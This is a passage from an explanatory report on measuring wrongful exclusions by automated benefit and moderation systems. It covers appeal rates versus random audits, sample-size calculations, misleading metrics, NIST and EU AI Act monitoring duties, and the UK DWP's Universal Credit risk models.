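| Upper bound from appeals | 49,000 / 50,000 | 98% |
| Overturn rate | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50% |
| Wrongful share from the audit | 90 / 600 | 15% (12.1% to 17.9%) |

The audit implies that about 7,500 of the 50,000 exclusions (15%) were wrongful, with a range of roughly 6,100 to 8,900. If the appeal decisions were all correct, 1,000 of those 7,500 people (13%) appealed and won, and the other 6,500 never appealed. Of the 42,500 people the agency was right to exclude, 1,000 (2.4%) appealed and lost. The wrongly excluded were therefore 5.7 times as likely to appeal, which is why half of the appeals succeeded although only 15% of exclusions were wrongful. A newspaper could cite the appeal success rate to report that the system is wrong half the time, and the agency could reply that it has had to correct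 only 2% of its decisions. Both figures are accurate and consistent with the audit.

The sample can also be used to check the reviewers. Of the 600 people, about 24 are likely to have appealed and about 12 to have won. If the audit reviewers, who have not seen the appeal decisions, judge most of those 12 exclusions correct, either they are applying a different standard from the appeal staff or the appeals succeeded because of new documents.

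At the end of the year, the agency traces 200 of the 510 people whose exclusions the reviewers confirmed. It compares their cases with payroll and tenancy records and finds that six of the exclusions (3%) were wrongful. Applying that 3% to the 85% of exclusions that reviewers would confirm raises the overall wrongful share from 15% to 17.6%, or about 8,800 people, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The agency should publish both figures and compare each only with the same figure from other years. Otherwise, wrongful exclusions will appear to have risen in the first year with tracing.

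The audit is slow to reveal a sudden fault. Suppose a faulty data feed wrongly stops another 1,000 payments in one week. The random sample would include about 12 of them, and reviewers might not reach those cases for a month. But if 13% of the people affected appeal, the agency will receive about 130 appeals on top of its usual 38 a week.

### How many cases it takes to see a change

Suppose a software update raises the wrongful share from 15% to 20%. By convention, analysts accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The number of cases they need from each year is approximately

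n = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two wrongful shares, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which reflects the two chosen risks. For a rise from 15% to 20%, n is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 900.

| Wrongful shares to tell apart | Cases needed in each year or group |
|---|---|
| 15% and 18% | 2,400 |
| 15% and 20% | 900 |
| 15% and 25% | 250 |
| 15% and 30% | 120 |

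With 600 cases in each year, the agency would have only a 63% chance of detecting the rise to 20%. If it enlarged only the second year's sample, it would need about 1,500 cases that year, because the first year's estimate would still be imprecise. If it had kept the evidence from the first year, it could instead review another 300 cases from that year and 900 from the second, for a total of 1,200.

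The same numbers apply when comparing two groups of people in a single year. If one group accounts for a tenth of all exclusions, a simple random sample of 600 will contain only about 60 of its cases, and the margin of error for the gap between the groups will be nearly ten percentage points. Drawing 300 cases from each group would be enough to distinguish a share of 15% in one group from 25% in the other, but the agency would then have to weight the results to get the overall share.

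Monthly figures are much less precise. With fifty cases a month, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the wrongful share might appear to double or halve by chance. An agency that tests for a change every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Setting the monthly level at 0.4% lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect.

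### How monitoring can mislead

Complaints can fall simply because complaining has become harder. Suppose the agency replaces its telephone appeal line with an online form that requires a login. Appeals fall from 2,000 to 1,000, and half still succeed. The agency can truthfully announce that successful appeals have halved, but if 15% of exclusions are still wrongful, another 500 people have no remedy. The audit would show that the wrongful share had not fallen. Counting the people who start the form but don't finish it would help explain why appeals fell.

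Changing a definition can have a similar effect. Suppose 10,000 of the agency's 50,000 exclusions were for missed interviews, and 3,500 of those were wrongful. If the agency starts recording missed interviews as withdrawals by the applicant, it has 40,000 exclusions left, of which 4,000 are wrongful. The wrongful share falls from 15% to 10% although the agency treats everyone as before. An agency that changes a definition should apply both the old and new definitions to the same sample for at least a year.

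Narrow definitions can also leave a question unanswered. In October 2026, a British member of Parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the results varied by protected characteristic, such as age or race. The reply from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the figures. But since 2021, DWP has used a model to flag risky requests for advance payments, which staff then review and may refuse, as described by Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

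Targets that count only wrongful admissions reward an agency for excluding more people, as the payment error rate does in the US food-benefit programme. Savings targets carry the same risk. DWP's Targeted Case Review programme checks claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) puts the programme's savings at £901 million in the 2024–25 financial year, including overpayments that would have continued if DWP had not found the error. The same method would presumably count a wrongful cut to someone's payments as a saving, at least until someone corrected it. The figures do not include a count of payments wrongly reduced or stopped.

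The wrongful share of exclusions also falls when more ineligible people apply and the system correctly excludes them, even if it turns away just as many eligible people as before. A report should therefore always give the number of wrongful exclusions as well as the share.

### What official bodies ask for

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), based on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, its infrastructure, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. None of the category definitions mentions people whom a system turns away, although wrongful exclusions could fit under several of them.

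The NIST report describes problems but sets no requirements, so it would not by itself reveal people who never complain. Workshop participants said there were no standards to monitor against, and one called the measurement of uncertainty "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Another said the incidents people track depend heavily on news coverage, so tracking them is a poor way to find errors that draw no attention. Practitioners also asked for guidance on field studies, which could find people who never complain if researchers sampled from everyone the system had dealt with. NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists as an open question how to reduce the monitoring burden on users, which is a reason to prefer random audits to complaints.

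The EU AI Act goes further and makes monitoring a legal duty. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so many systems that block payments may fall outside the duty.

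Article 72 does not require a random sample of exclusions. The provider may rely on data from the organisations that use its system, and those organisations may know only about the people who complained. Monitoring would therefore find wrongly excluded people who did not complain only if the provider's plan included an audit, a holdout or tracing. Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a yearly trace, so tracing once a year would depend on organisations choosing to keep the logs longer.

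The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Operators should check the amended Act for the dates that now apply.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a measure of wrongful exclusions. Online services that remove content or suspend accounts must publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, though most small companies are exempt. The report must include indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of any automated tools. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language, which could reveal a system that works well only in English.

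How a platform calculates this error rate determines whether it includes people who never complain. The agency in the earlier example would report 2% if it divided its successful appeals by all its exclusions, but 15% if it reviewed a random sample. As with Meta's claim, the platform would also have to separate wrongful removals from missed violations.

### What the UK's welfare test should record

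DWP is testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all decisions. A review can lead DWP to reduce or stop someone's payments, though selection for review is not itself an exclusion.

By March 2025, before this test, DWP had completed 1,149,940 reviews and found 21% of the claims incorrect, including some that were underpaid. The share fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, as the programme grew. A model that picked out incorrect claims more reliably would spare many people a needless review. But a higher share of claims found incorrect would be an improvement only if the findings were right, so the test has to be able to check them.

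DWP's earlier model, for Universal Credit advances, shows both good practice and a serious gap. An advance is a repayable payment to someone waiting for their first regular payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff review a random sample of requests alongside those the model flags, and are not told the risk rating or which requests the model flagged.

DWP then counts every flagged request that staff refuse as a correct referral, so it records wrongful refusals as successes for the model. Trendall reports that staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. If independent reviewers rechecked a random sample of 600 of those refusals, DWP could estimate the share that were wrongful to within four percentage points.

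According to the assessment, the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection at finding fraud. This ratio doesn't give the underlying fraud rates, which could be 29% of flagged requests and 10% of the random sample, or 2.9% and 1%. It is also unclear how the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If each group made up half the sample and the results were unweighted, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the sample at least half the fraud rate of flagged requests. DWP probably drew the same fraction of each group or weighted the results. Recording each case's chance of selection would remove this ambiguity.

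Comparisons between groups need the underlying rates too. The model was 0.83 times as likely to flag a request from a couple as one from a single claimant, and staff were 0.24 times as likely to refuse a couple's flagged request. DWP called this a good outcome because both rates were lower for couples, but couples may still have faced more needless checks. Suppose the model flagged 100 of every 1,000 requests from single claimants, and staff refused half of those. The model would then have flagged 83 of every 1,000 requests from couples, and staff would have refused 12% of those. Staff would have cleared 50 flagged requests from single claimants and 73 from couples. If staff instead refused fewer than about 21% of the flagged requests from single claimants, single claimants would have faced more needless checks. The ratios alone don't show which group did.

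Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could measure, because too few people with flagged requests had answered its optional equality questions. For the new test, DWP could put more effort into getting answers from a random sample of claimants than it can into getting them from everyone.

The new test should compare claims selected by the model with claims selected by the existing method and claims selected at random. Reviewers should not know how each claim was selected. For each claim, the test should record the following.

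| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Score, model version, method of selection and chance of selection | Whether the model finds more incorrect claims than the alternatives |
| Dates of the first contact, the reply, and any suspension or restoration of payments | How long entitled people went without money |
| Whether DWP acted on evidence or because the claimant did not reply | How many findings rest on silence |
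| Original decision, any appeal and any later correction | How many mistakes the ordinary process catches |
| Result of an independent recheck, for a random sample | The wrongful share, including people who never complained |

Recording the dates may require a change of practice. The Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review* cites a 2023 reply in which DWP said it did not record how long it took to contact claimants under review. Interviews can help decide what else to ask. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. That is too few to estimate an error rate, but such interviews can reveal problems that a case file leaves out.

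Complaints are unlikely to supply the missing data. In February 2026, a minister said that claimants are told when DWP may have made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Because staff make the decisions in the new test, that notice may not apply, and a claimant may never learn that a model selected them. The independent recheck should therefore cover every kind of negative result, including claims that DWP closed because nobody replied.
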